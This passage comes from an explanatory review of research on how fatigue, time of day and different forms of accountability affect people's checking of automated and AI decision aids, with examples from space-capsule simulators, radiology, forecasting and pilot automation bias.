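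Shift length is the hardest of the three to interpret because several things change with it. By the tenth hour, a person has usually been awake and working longer than in the first. They have also seen more of the aid's output, and the cases may be different.

### What tired people protect

The psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model explains why tired people often perform better than expected. According to the model, people under strain work harder to protect the goal they consider most important and let less important goals slip. A tired cook might still get every dish right but stop wiping down the counters.

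Hockey and colleagues (1998), in *Effects of Sleep-Deprivation and User-Interface on Complex Performance*, tested the model with a simplified life-support system. Sixteen people ran it after a normal night and after a night without sleep. With one control panel, they could look up any reading at any time, and with the other, the computer decided when they could. Sleep loss did not affect the main task with either panel. It changed people's strategies and impaired their secondary tasks only when the computer controlled access to the readings. People also reported more effort after losing sleep, and the increase was greater where they maintained their performance well.

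The model does not predict whether tired people will check an aid more or less. It implies that they will keep checking if they regard it as part of the main task, but that checking will be among the first things they drop if they regard it as optional.

### The 2011 sleep-loss experiment

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology, who had also run the earlier AutoCAMS experiments, tested this in 2011. They had reason to expect either outcome. In earlier studies, people who had lost a night's sleep collected less information when supervising a system, which suggested that they would check less. But in other studies, people kept awake for up to 36 hours took fewer risks, which suggested that they would check more.

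The researchers trained 32 engineering students to diagnose and repair faults in the simulated space capsule. Each student then had two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. Half had the day session first. The students got up at 8 a.m. on the day of testing, so they had been awake for more than 20 hours when the night session started.

Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Students diagnosed the faults alone in the first and last blocks and with an aid in the middle three. The aid proposed a diagnosis, and for half the students it also carried out the repair if they confirmed it. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

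The aid was right 36 times in a row over the two sessions, then misdiagnosed one extra fault near the end of the second. The error came during the day for 16 students and at night for the other 16.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Relevant readings opened | 92% | 97% |
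| Sleepiness (1 = wide awake, 7 = nearly asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |

The extra three seconds are weak evidence on their own, because tired people are slower at most things. But the students also opened more of the readings needed to verify the diagnosis.

The small rise in checking, from 92% by day to 97% at night, could account for the large fall in errors because the daytime average includes a group who had cut back their checking. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had checked less and less as the session went on. For the fault that the aid got wrong, they opened only 61.5% of the relevant readings, while the nine who caught the mistake opened all of them. At night, everyone kept checking at a high rate.

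Without the aid, students were about as accurate at night as by day, so the drop in errors doesn't seem to reflect a general change in how well they diagnosed faults. However, no unaided group diagnosed the extra fault.

Their care at night made the work feel more effortful and slowed their clicks on the icon that appeared at random, though they recorded the carbon dioxide level as reliably as by day. Students whose aid carried out repairs dealt with faults as quickly at night as by day. When the experimenters took the aid away for the last block, these students had much more trouble working by hand at night than by day. Students whose aid only proposed a diagnosis had no extra trouble at night.

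All this fits Hockey's model if the students saw checking as part of the main task. They probably did, because the experimenters had told them to check. Workers who haven't been told to check, or whose manager praises speed, might see checking as secondary and drop it.

### How much weight the result can bear

Each student met only one wrong diagnosis, so the comparison of seven with one is based on 32 yes-or-no results. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the p-value would have been 0.11. The data are compatible with a reduction of roughly 7 to 61 percentage points. With groups this small, only a very large difference can reach significance, so the observed 38 points may well exaggerate the true effect.

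The evidence on checking is stronger because it comes from comparing each student with themselves over many faults. It makes a large increase in complacency at night unlikely, at least under these conditions.

Those conditions were undemanding, with a fault about every seven minutes and only small secondary tasks. The researchers suggest that students may have checked partly to stay awake. In the cost-benefit account, this would lower the cost of a check, c, because looking through the readings is more bearable than sitting still at five in the morning. A doctor with a full waiting room at that hour doesn't need checks to stay awake, and each check delays another patient.

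The experiment also combined sleep loss with the body clock's low point, so it can't show which of them made students more careful. And it tested only one night of sleep loss. Students can make an extra effort for four hours when they know they can sleep afterwards, but someone who sleeps five hours a night for months may not be able to keep that up.

### The body clock without a sleepless night

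Clegg and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the body clock by testing 49 people on AutoCAMS at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up. People who get up for a 5 a.m. appointment have probably slept less than usual, so the study doesn't fully separate the body clock from sleep loss.

The early group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, and the difference was clearest before the aid's first wrong diagnosis. They also took more steps to confirm that diagnosis than the previous, correct one, while the afternoon group took about as many for both. So the Berlin finding that people check more at night may not depend on losing a whole night's sleep.

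But the extra checking did not lead to significantly better diagnoses. When the aid was wrong for the first time, only 17% of all repairs were correct. Clegg and colleagues had given participants 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and a short practice, while the Berlin students had practised for four hours and passed a test. Many of the less practised participants may have been unable to tell from the readings that the diagnosis was wrong. In that case, a check had a low chance (d) of revealing the error at any time of day.

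The participants used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at both times of day. They noticed a red warning light 85% of the times it came on at 5 p.m., but only 64% at 5 a.m. The drop appeared only when steering was difficult. Participants in earlier research had rated the monitoring task as boring and unimportant, so this is the kind of failure Hockey's model predicts. Watching an automated system may suffer in the same way when it is the boring, unimportant part of someone's job.

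### Trained personnel after 24 hours awake

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 military personnel trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. The participants did this task in four sessions over about 24 hours. In three of the sessions, an aid circled possible targets, and they had to accept or reject each one.

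Participants in Smith and colleagues' study accepted 26.8% of the aid's wrong suggestions when rested, 21.2% in a session that began at 12:30 a.m. and 23.1% at 7 the next morning. There was no sign of an increase with fatigue. Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not change this kind of error, but their Bayes factor was 1.01, which means that the data were about equally likely whether or not the rate had changed.

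The night sessions always came last, so practice could have hidden some harm from fatigue. The personnel averaged 73 minutes to finish the last session, compared with 103 when rested. Smith and colleagues also ran no night session without the aid. They think the participants' experience, not the aid, probably kept detection steady, because an earlier group had also done well overnight without an aid.

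Fatigue did seem to affect people's opinions. Their trust in the aid fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although they used it much as before. They also became more confident about their own false alarms, from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object. Higher confidence could also make people less likely to recheck a wrong answer.

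### Leaning on advice that can't be checked

A different experiment found that sleep loss increases reliance on advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), Häusser, Leder and colleagues asked 96 students to estimate the distances between European cities. Forty-six had been awake for 24 hours and 50 had slept normally. After each estimate, students saw an earlier participant's estimate and could revise their own.

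On average, the sleepless students moved 43% of the way towards the advice and the rested students 34%. Most of the difference arose with a mediocre adviser, whose estimates were off by 55%. The sleepless students moved 34% of the way towards this adviser's estimates and the rested students 22%. With a much better adviser, the sleepless students moved 53% of the way and the rested students 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

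The students' own first estimates were nearly as bad as the mediocre adviser's, off by about 52% in the sleepless group and 46% in the rested group. Averaging two independent guesses of similar quality usually gives a better answer than either alone, so moving a third of the way towards the adviser was probably sensible and not a sign of overreliance. The rested students may have adjusted their estimates too little.

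The advice came from people, not machines, and the students could not check it. Their inability to check may explain why the result differs from the one in Berlin. People who feel slow and unreliable can compensate by checking more carefully if they have evidence to check, but otherwise they can only compensate by relying on the adviser. Testing this explanation would require giving sleep-deprived people the same advice with and without a way to check it.

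In the city experiment, the sleepless group started at 8 a.m. and the rested group at 10 a.m., both well after the body clock's low point. The difference between them is therefore mostly due to sleep loss, whereas the extra checking in Clegg and colleagues' experiment is mostly due to the time of day.

### Decline during a session

Even well-rested people can notice less as a session goes on. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single automation failure, people doing several tasks caught the failure more often when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People doing a simple watching task showed the same decline, so it may have little to do with automation. People who had only the gauges to watch did equally well early and late.

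Longer sessions don't always produce this decline either. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, students were no slower to notice the aid's second miss than its first, even though the second came near the end of a two-hour session.

But missing a silent failure is different from accepting bad advice. *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues, 2019) examines how often people agreed with an aid over two hours. A shorter paper, *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016), reports the same experiment. Each of 131 students supervised four simulated drones. In the harder of two image tasks, an aid marked the tanks it classified as hostile, and the student had to authorize or refuse a strike. The aid was right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and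 60% of the time for the others.

The work was deliberately dull, with about two events a minute, and the students' engagement fell sharply. On the harder task, their agreement with the aid also fell, especially among students with the less reliable aid. It should have risen if tired people save effort by leaving decisions to the aid. Wohleber and colleagues judged that students relied on the aid too much at the start and too little by the end.

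They suggest that tired students came to see judging the aid as one more task and stopped bothering with it. That is possible, but approving whatever the aid proposed would have been easier still. Three other explanations deserve attention:

- Students may have learned how often the aid was wrong. That would explain why agreement fell further with the less reliable aid.
- Tired students may have made more random mistakes. Someone who guesses between two options agrees with any aid only half the time, so guessing lowers agreement with an aid that is usually right.
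- Fatigue may have had little to do with it. Students who felt less engaged at the end did not depend on the aid significantly more or less than the others.

Since the measure mixes right and wrong advice, it also can't show whether students got better or worse at rejecting the aid's mistakes.

With the less reliable aid, the students' accuracy on the harder task held up for 45 minutes, declined for about an hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and Wohleber and colleagues think this prompted a final effort. If so, the students could have done better earlier, and the decline was partly due to motivation.

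### Tired drivers and switching automation on

Research on driving supports the idea that tired people hand work over to automation. According to Wohleber and colleagues, a 2012 simulator study by Neubauer and colleagues found that fatigued drivers were more likely to turn on automation. Drivers could let the car drive itself for five minutes at a time. Those who did became more distressed during the drive than those who didn't, so the automation does not seem to have given them much relief.

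A driver who switches automation on is choosing to delegate the work, which is different from accepting a mistake it makes. The drone students did not choose whether to turn their aid on, because its answer was already in front of them. Fatigue could therefore make people more willing to turn on an aid without making them more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

Drivers also chose whether to use the automation, so the same pattern could come from people who tire easily and like gadgets.

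### Habit or fatigue

Reliance can also grow with experience, even in people who are not tired. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes a study in which overreliance on an AI's recommendations increased with repeated use, even when people used it only in short sessions spread over a longer period. Tiredness cannot easily explain that increase, and it is more likely that people got used to accepting the recommendations.

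The daytime students in Berlin who checked less and less may have been developing the same habit. They had seen dozens of correct diagnoses and had no reason to be exhausted by early afternoon.

Measuring again after a rest can distinguish fatigue from habit. Suppose a reviewer accepts 20% of an aid's mistakes in the first hour of work and 35% in the fourth. If the rate is back to 20% the next morning, the reviewer was probably tired. If it is still 35%, the reviewer has probably formed a habit, and more breaks will do little to change it. Occasionally including a case in which the aid is known to be wrong might help more, since students who had met a wrong diagnosis early in Reichenbach and colleagues' 2010 experiment went on checking nearly everything.

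### Long shifts

There seems to be little direct evidence on how reliance changes during a shift. Most of the relevant field research measures how many errors radiologists make, not how they use an aid.

Yee (2020) reported in *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* that errors in reading CT scans of the body are more common on evening and night shifts, among both fully qualified radiologists and trainees. In another study, of more than 97,000 screening mammograms, less experienced radiologists called back more patients and raised more false alarms when they had worked more hours that day, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet.

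These radiologists became more inclined to see a problem as the day went on, which complicates the usual picture of a tired person letting things through. Late in a long day, a radiologist using an AI that marks suspicious areas might accept more of its false alarms, which would increase commission errors. But the radiologist might also be more likely to call a patient back when the AI wrongly marks nothing, which would reduce omission errors.

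*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that emergency reports at one hospital needed correction slightly less often at night than by day, though the difference was not significant. Its radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The hospital also limits shifts to 12 hours and gives staff 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours afterwards. The lighter load and the rest may offset the effects of working at night, but the comparison can't show which matters more.

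Older research is harder to apply now that working patterns have changed. Radiology has largely replaced 24- to 36-hour duties with separate night shifts, according to *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents*. The older duties combined long hours, lost sleep and night work. A radiologist on a separate night shift may have slept for most of the day, so working against the body clock could now be a larger problem than long hours or lost sleep.

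AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* also reported signs that performance in interpreting radiology images declined during a reading session. The researchers warned that readers might have been adapting to the set of test images, in which case the decline would not occur in ordinary practice.

Studies of AI in radiology usually don't examine fatigue. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms. Where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists reading without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. This comparison shows the harm from the AI's misses, but not whether long hours increase that harm.

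The question matters in practice because some researchers have suggested that AI might offset fatigue. *'Hungry judge effect'*, in Radiology Business, described their study, in which radiologists' reports on MRI scans varied with the time of day.

A hospital could test this by withholding the AI's output on a random sample of cases throughout each shift, using a test set where wrong or missing output harms no patient. The cases read without AI would show how much radiologists' own accuracy falls over the shift, and the rest would show whether wrong output also reduces their accuracy more. Assigning cases at random would keep the hard ones from collecting at the end of the shift. The hospital should also record how quickly radiologists respond to calls and other interruptions, because tired people in the laboratory often kept up their main task but did worse on smaller duties like these.

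## What accountability is and how it affects judgement

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone who can reward or punish. For example, a pharmacist is accountable if she knows that the head of department will ask about any unusual dose. Some people hope that accountability prevents overreliance on automation, because someone who has to explain a decision should take more care over it. Psychologists have tested that idea since the early 1980s, mostly in tasks with no automation, and found that some forms of accountability improve judgement and others make it worse.

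A loan officer who answers to a committee can be accountable in different ways. The committee may consist of credit experts or of sales managers who know little about credit. It may judge how she reached each decision, for example by asking which documents she read (process accountability), or how her decisions turned out, perhaps by counting the loans that borrowers failed to repay (outcome accountability). She may find out that she has to explain a decision either before or after she makes it. She may or may not know what the committee would like to hear. If she explains a decision poorly, she may be briefly embarrassed or lose her job.

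### Responsibility, incentives and being watched

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself to others. A hiker who spends a night alone in a mountain hut is responsible for putting out the fire, but is not accountable for it if nobody will ever ask who stayed there.

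Incentives alone don't make people accountable, because they don't require anyone to explain their decisions. A fruit picker paid by the kilo has a reason to work fast but doesn't have to justify his pace to anyone. Surveillance produces a record, but a cashier under a camera is accountable only if he expects someone to watch the recording and question him about it. The mere presence of other people is even weaker, since a stranger on a train may see someone's crossword but won't ask about the answers. Not all researchers make this distinction, and *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* lists another person's presence among the ways to impose accountability.

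Accountability and task importance can affect judgement differently. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) cites earlier work in which making a task more important worsened people's overconfidence, while accountability reduced it. We therefore can't infer the effect of accountability from Johnson's finding that higher stakes increased overreliance on an AI.

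Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, tested which part of accountability reduces self-enhancement. They had 150 students write a short essay and grade it themselves on an 11-point scale. Students who expected to defend their grades under their own names gave themselves an average of 7.21, compared with 8.27 for those who didn't expect to defend their grades. A third group, who had to justify their grades in writing but anonymously, averaged 7.94, which was not significantly different from the unaccountable group's average.

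Having to give reasons was therefore not enough to make students more modest. A further experiment traced the effect to the expectation of being evaluated. But the anonymous condition was a weak test of giving reasons, because only 28 of the 49 students who answered a question about it believed they would have to justify their grades, compared with 40 of 45 in the group that used their names.

### Conforming, thinking harder and defending oneself

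The psychologist Philip Tetlock assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer not to think harder than necessary. From this he makes three predictions. People who know their audience's views will shift their own towards them. People who don't know those views and haven't yet taken a position will try to anticipate objections, which makes their thinking more self-critical. People who have already taken a position will spend their effort defending it.

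Tetlock tested all three with Richard Boettger and Linda Skitka, who later ran the 1999 flight experiment. They asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their views in a recorded discussion with another participant. The experimenters told some of those expecting a discussion that the other participant was liberal, told some that the participant was conservative, and gave the rest no description. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts from 1, for a single point of view, to 7, for several points of view with complex connections between them.

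| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability led people to think in clearly more complex ways only when they did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position. After taking a position, accountable people thought in simpler terms than anonymous people did.

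People also adjusted what they said to suit the listener. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, those who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position averaged 4.80 when anonymous, 5.49 when answering to a liberal and 4.37 when answering to a conservative. This conformity disappeared among people who had to state a position first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be almost automatic. Time to think seems to have helped people work out how to agree with the listener.

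The improvement in thinking was modest. Even the best group averaged 2.05, below the 3 that a person scores for clearly recognizing two sides of an issue. The experiment also can't show that complex thinking is more accurate, because political opinions don't have correct answers.

Other experiments provide some evidence that accountability improves judgement. In a study by Tetlock and Kim, accountable people predicted strangers' answers to a personality test more accurately and with more realistic confidence. Tetlock also found that accountability stopped people from giving too much weight to the evidence they read first in a legal case. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his early work, the timing mattered in that experiment. Someone who learns only after reading the evidence that they must justify a verdict can't go back and read it more carefully.

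### When thinking harder makes judgement worse

More complex thinking helps if people have been ignoring useful evidence, but it can hurt if the extra evidence is useless. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, told students that the grade average at their university was about 3.0, then asked them to predict a fellow student's average. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis.

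When given only the study hours, unaccountable students predicted grades 0.58 points from the average, and accountable students 0.62. Adding the irrelevant details reduced these distances to 0.32 for unaccountable students and 0.11 for accountable students. The details therefore cancelled most of what accountable students inferred from the hours. One accountable student took the cheerfulness of the student being judged as a sign of superficiality, and hence of poor grades. A second task, judging whether a man was likely to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

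When the additional details were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 points from the average, against 0.67), which suggests they were not just being cautious. They used more of everything they read but did not become better at telling what was useful.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on accountability and concluded that only a narrow kind encourages self-critical thought. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people decide, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience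 and said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

Few workplaces meet all these conditions. Wilkins points out that employees usually know what their manager thinks. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasize the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate.

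Accountability may also do little to reduce errors that don't come from a lack of thought. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, studied people's tendency to judge wrongdoers more kindly when they themselves benefit from the wrongdoing. In one experiment, 644 people read about offences such as cheating in an exam, and half were told they would have to explain their judgements in a recorded interview. The bias was about the same in both groups. However, the test was weaker than the sample size suggests, because people who weren't told about an interview also expected to some extent to explain their judgements (they rated this expectation 4.6 on a seven-point scale, against 5.5 in the other group). In a separate experiment, a short explanation of the bias removed it. People may need to know which mistake to look for,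 and they don't learn this from being asked to explain their judgements.

### The case for judging the process

Process accountability means judging people by how they make decisions rather than by the outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes two main arguments for it. Judging by outcomes can be unfair, because a surgeon can do everything right and lose the patient while a careless colleague gets lucky. It also doesn't show either surgeon how to improve. The main objection to process accountability is that employees may go through the approved steps as a ritual and use them as an excuse when things go wrong.

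In early experiments, process accountability mostly led to better judgements than outcome accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Process accountability led them to use more of the available information, which improved their judgements only when the information was relevant. This is consistent with Tetlock and Boettger's results. Outcome accountability mainly made judgements vary more for reasons unrelated to the right answer.

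Patil and colleagues doubt that such comparisons were fair. In several experiments, including Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's, people in the outcome condition only received a bonus for good results and never had to face anyone, which is closer to an incentive than to accountability. People in the process conditions usually expected an interview, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views.

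The experimenters also rarely told participants what a good process was. Someone who doesn't know the standard has to prepare for any question, whereas an employee with a checklist can just complete it. Process accountability may therefore produce more careful thought in a laboratory than in an office.

The benefit also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people combined several clues into one judgement. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. For example, low mileage is an advantage in a two-year-old car, but in a 20-year-old car it may mean that someone has tampered with the meter. *Justifying the judgment process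 affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found no benefit.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two forms over a much longer period. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to process accountability, outcome accountability or a hybrid of the two. From August 2014 to June 2015, the volunteers estimated the probability of up to 137 world events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. They could revise each forecast until the question closed.

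All the forecasters took the same 90-minute course in forecasting. Those under outcome accountability then received accuracy scores about three times a month. Those under process accountability received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of that score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The process group also learned how the questions turned out, but didn't see their accuracy scores until the season ended.

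Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the outcome is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. If there are two answers and someone gives 75% to the correct one and 25% to the other, they score (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)², or 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

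| | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a comment that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process accountability | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was significantly more accurate than the process group (p < 0.001). The outcome group scored about as well as a forecaster who always assigned a 63% probability to the correct one of two answers, and the process group about as well as one who always assigned it 59%. Among individual forecasters, the difference was only 0.018, and it disappeared on a second measure of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions that appeared early in the season, and the gap opened only on later ones.

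The process group wrote more persuasive comments, presumably because they had practised explaining themselves. About 85% of the changes that readers made were improvements, whichever group had written the comment. So process accountability improved other people's forecasts more often, though each change was no more likely to be an improvement. The hybrid group came close to the best on both counts.

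The tournament is weaker evidence that accountability is better than no accountability. People without it scored 0.411, far worse than the others, but they had also received no training and no feedback on their forecasts. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. Training made no significant difference in a separate comparison, but feedback might have, because it helps people learn from their mistakes.

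Feedback and duration probably explain much of the contrast with the earlier experiments. Those experiments lasted a single session, so people held accountable for outcomes were under pressure to be right but had little chance to learn how. The forecasters had ten months and received frequent scores. World politics also keeps changing, so no set of guidelines can cover everything that matters, and forecasters accountable only for accuracy were free to depart from them. The process score may also have been a handicap, because adding links could take time away from forecasting.

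### What this predicts for checking an aid

Under the cost-benefit account, penalizing skipped checks should encourage checking more than penalizing errors does. But a penalty applies only if someone discovers the error or the skipped check. Outcome accountability therefore raises the value of a check by p × d × q × A, where p is still the chance that the aid is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals this, q is the chance that an error is discovered, and A is the penalty for it. Process accountability raises the value by r × S, where r is the chance that someone notices a skipped check and S is the penalty for skipping it.

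Suppose that p is 5% and d is 80%, as before, one error in ten comes to light, and a supervisor inspects one case in ten. To add 3 units to the value of a check, the supervisor could impose a penalty of 30 units for each skipped check found by inspection, or 750 units for each error that comes to light.

Unless the supervisor also asks what the readings meant, process accountability may lead people to open the readings without comparing them, as some of Reichenbach and colleagues' students did. An open-ended demand for reasons could instead lead people to pile up irrelevant details and talk themselves out of correct advice, as the accountable students did with the tennis player.

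Outcome accountability leaves people free to choose which cases to check. Suppose that an aid makes five errors in 100 cases, four of them among 20 cases of a recognizable type, and that a check catches 80% of errors. On average, checking only those 20 cases would catch 3.2 errors, while checking all 100 would catch 4 but take five times the effort. People have a reason to look for this shortcut if they are accountable for errors, but not if they are accountable for skipped checks. They also need feedback to find it. Someone who handles 100 cases a week, always follows the aid and hears about one error in ten would learn of only one mistake every two weeks.

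Timing and the audience's views should matter under either form. A reviewer who has to explain an approval after giving it will probably look for reasons why it was right. If the reviewer's manager is known to admire the aid, the reviewer can expect following it to be easier to defend than overruling it, so accountability could increase overreliance. If the manager distrusts the aid, the same pressure could lead the reviewer to reject good advice.

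Telling people that they will have to justify their decisions may not affect omission errors much, because a person who never notices a problem makes no decision about it and so prepares no explanation. For accountability to affect these errors more, people would have to expect questions about how they kept watch, including when the aid gave no alerts.

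## Experiments that made users of automated aids accountable

Airline pilots answer to their employers, to regulators and, after an accident, to investigators. In an experiment published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested whether making pilots explicitly accountable would reduce automation bias. In a simulator with automated aids, the pilots' omission errors reached 55%, and every pilot shut down an engine because of a false fire alert. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

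Two earlier summaries mention only the favourable result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe one experiment with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise report a benefit among people who felt accountable. Neither summary compares the people whom the researchers had made accountable with the rest, and without that comparison the word "ameliorating" in the second title is not justified.

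Careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable for the flight, so the feeling of accountability may not have caused the checking. A hypothetical group of 100 pilots, half of them careful, shows how this could produce the correlation. Careful pilots miss 20% of the automation's failures and the others miss 60%, whatever they feel about accountability.

| | Felt accountable | Did not |
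|---|---|---|
| Careful pilots | 40 | 10 |
| Other pilots | 15 | 35 |
| Failures missed by the whole column | 31% | 51% |

Pilots who felt accountable missed a smaller share of failures, by 20 percentage points, but the feeling may not have caused the difference. A pilot who has just checked everything has good reason to call himself accountable, so careful checking could have led to the feeling.

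The lack of a significant effect in the 1998 experiment is not strong evidence against accountability either. Professional pilots are used to having their flying assessed, so the researchers' instructions may have added little. If feeling accountable caused the whole 20-point gap in the example, and the instructions gave that feeling to an extra 20% of pilots, errors would fall by only four points, which a simulator experiment would be unlikely to detect.

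When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember cues that had not been there. This makes it harder to enforce accountability through interviews. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might sincerely cite signs of a fire that the cockpit never displayed, and an interviewer without a recording of the flight could believe the explanation.

### Accountable for accuracy, speed or steering

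In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick divided 181 people who were not pilots into five groups. One group was not accountable. Each of the other four expected to have to justify a different aspect of their work: their overall performance, their accuracy, their speed of response, or their tracking (how well they kept the joystick on target).

Only the groups accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors than the non-accountable group. The groups accountable for speed or tracking checked the aid less than the non-accountable group did.

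Participants used the flight-monitoring program from the 1999 experiment, and its design helps explain why accountability for speed or tracking reduced checking. The aid announced which button to press, so looking at the gauges first delayed the response. Participants who had to justify their response times therefore had a reason to follow the aid immediately.

Tracking competes with checking in a different way, by drawing the user's eyes away from the gauges. According to Skitka's report on the 1999 experiment, tracking was the task that demanded the most consistent attention. The 100 gauge and waypoint events came about 40 seconds apart on average, but the joystick target never stopped moving. The target was at the top right of the screen and the gauges were at the bottom left, so looking at the gauges meant looking away from the target.

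In the cost-benefit account, accountability for accuracy raises L, the loss from following wrong advice. Accountability for speed or tracking raises c, the cost of checking, because checking worsens the result the person must defend. If a pharmacy questions its staff about slow prescriptions but never about wrong ones, they may check its software less than if it didn't question them.

### Did the goal do the work?

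Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey objected in their 2010 review that the instructions in this experiment also set goals. People who expected to justify their accuracy had learned both that someone would question them and that accuracy was what mattered. Simply asking them to be accurate might have reduced their errors.

The table gives two hypothetical sets of results for the number of unflagged events missed, out of six. The goal accounts for nearly all of the difference in misses in the first set, and the expected interview does in the second.

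| | Goal does the work | Interview does the work |
|---|---|---|
| No goal, no interview | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy goal only | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Interview only | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy goal and interview | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The 2000 experiment had groups like those in the first and last rows, where the two sets of results are identical. It lacked the control group in the second row, in which participants would hear that accuracy matters most but would not expect to justify anything. A fair test of the other results would also need groups with a speed or tracking goal and no interview.

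The results for speed and tracking support the objection. If accountability made people more vigilant in general, these groups should have checked at least as much as the non-accountable group, but they checked less and put their effort into what their instructions emphasized.

The results for the group accountable for overall performance are harder to explain by goals alone, because "overall performance" does not single out any part of the job. Even so, people given this instruction learn that the gauges count as well as the steering. Without it, someone might reasonably concentrate on the joystick, which needs constant attention, and leave the rest to the aid.

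The goal and the interview may also have little effect without each other, perhaps because people care less about a goal if nobody will ask about it, and can't prepare for an interview if they can't guess what the questions will be about. In that case, the numbers in both middle rows of the table would be close to 2.4.

Some evidence suggests that people can become more critical of advice even without an audience. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made them more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy. These experiments do not show whether asking people to be accurate, without paying them, would have the same effect.

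Separating the two explanations would take a large experiment. Omission errors in Skitka's report had a standard deviation of about 1.5 out of six. With that spread, two groups of 36, roughly the size of those in the 2000 experiment, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one error. For the same chance of detecting a difference of half an error, each group would need about 140 people. The number needed is probably higher, because the standard deviation combines people who had the aid with unaided people, who missed almost nothing.

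The objection matters less to a manager who wants to reduce errors by whichever part of the instruction works. Managers nearly always hold people accountable for something in particular, and the experiment shows that their choice of what to hold people accountable for can reduce checking as well as increase it. The objection is more important if accountability is expensive, because the interviews are unnecessary if asking people to be accurate works just as well.

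### Choosing job applicants

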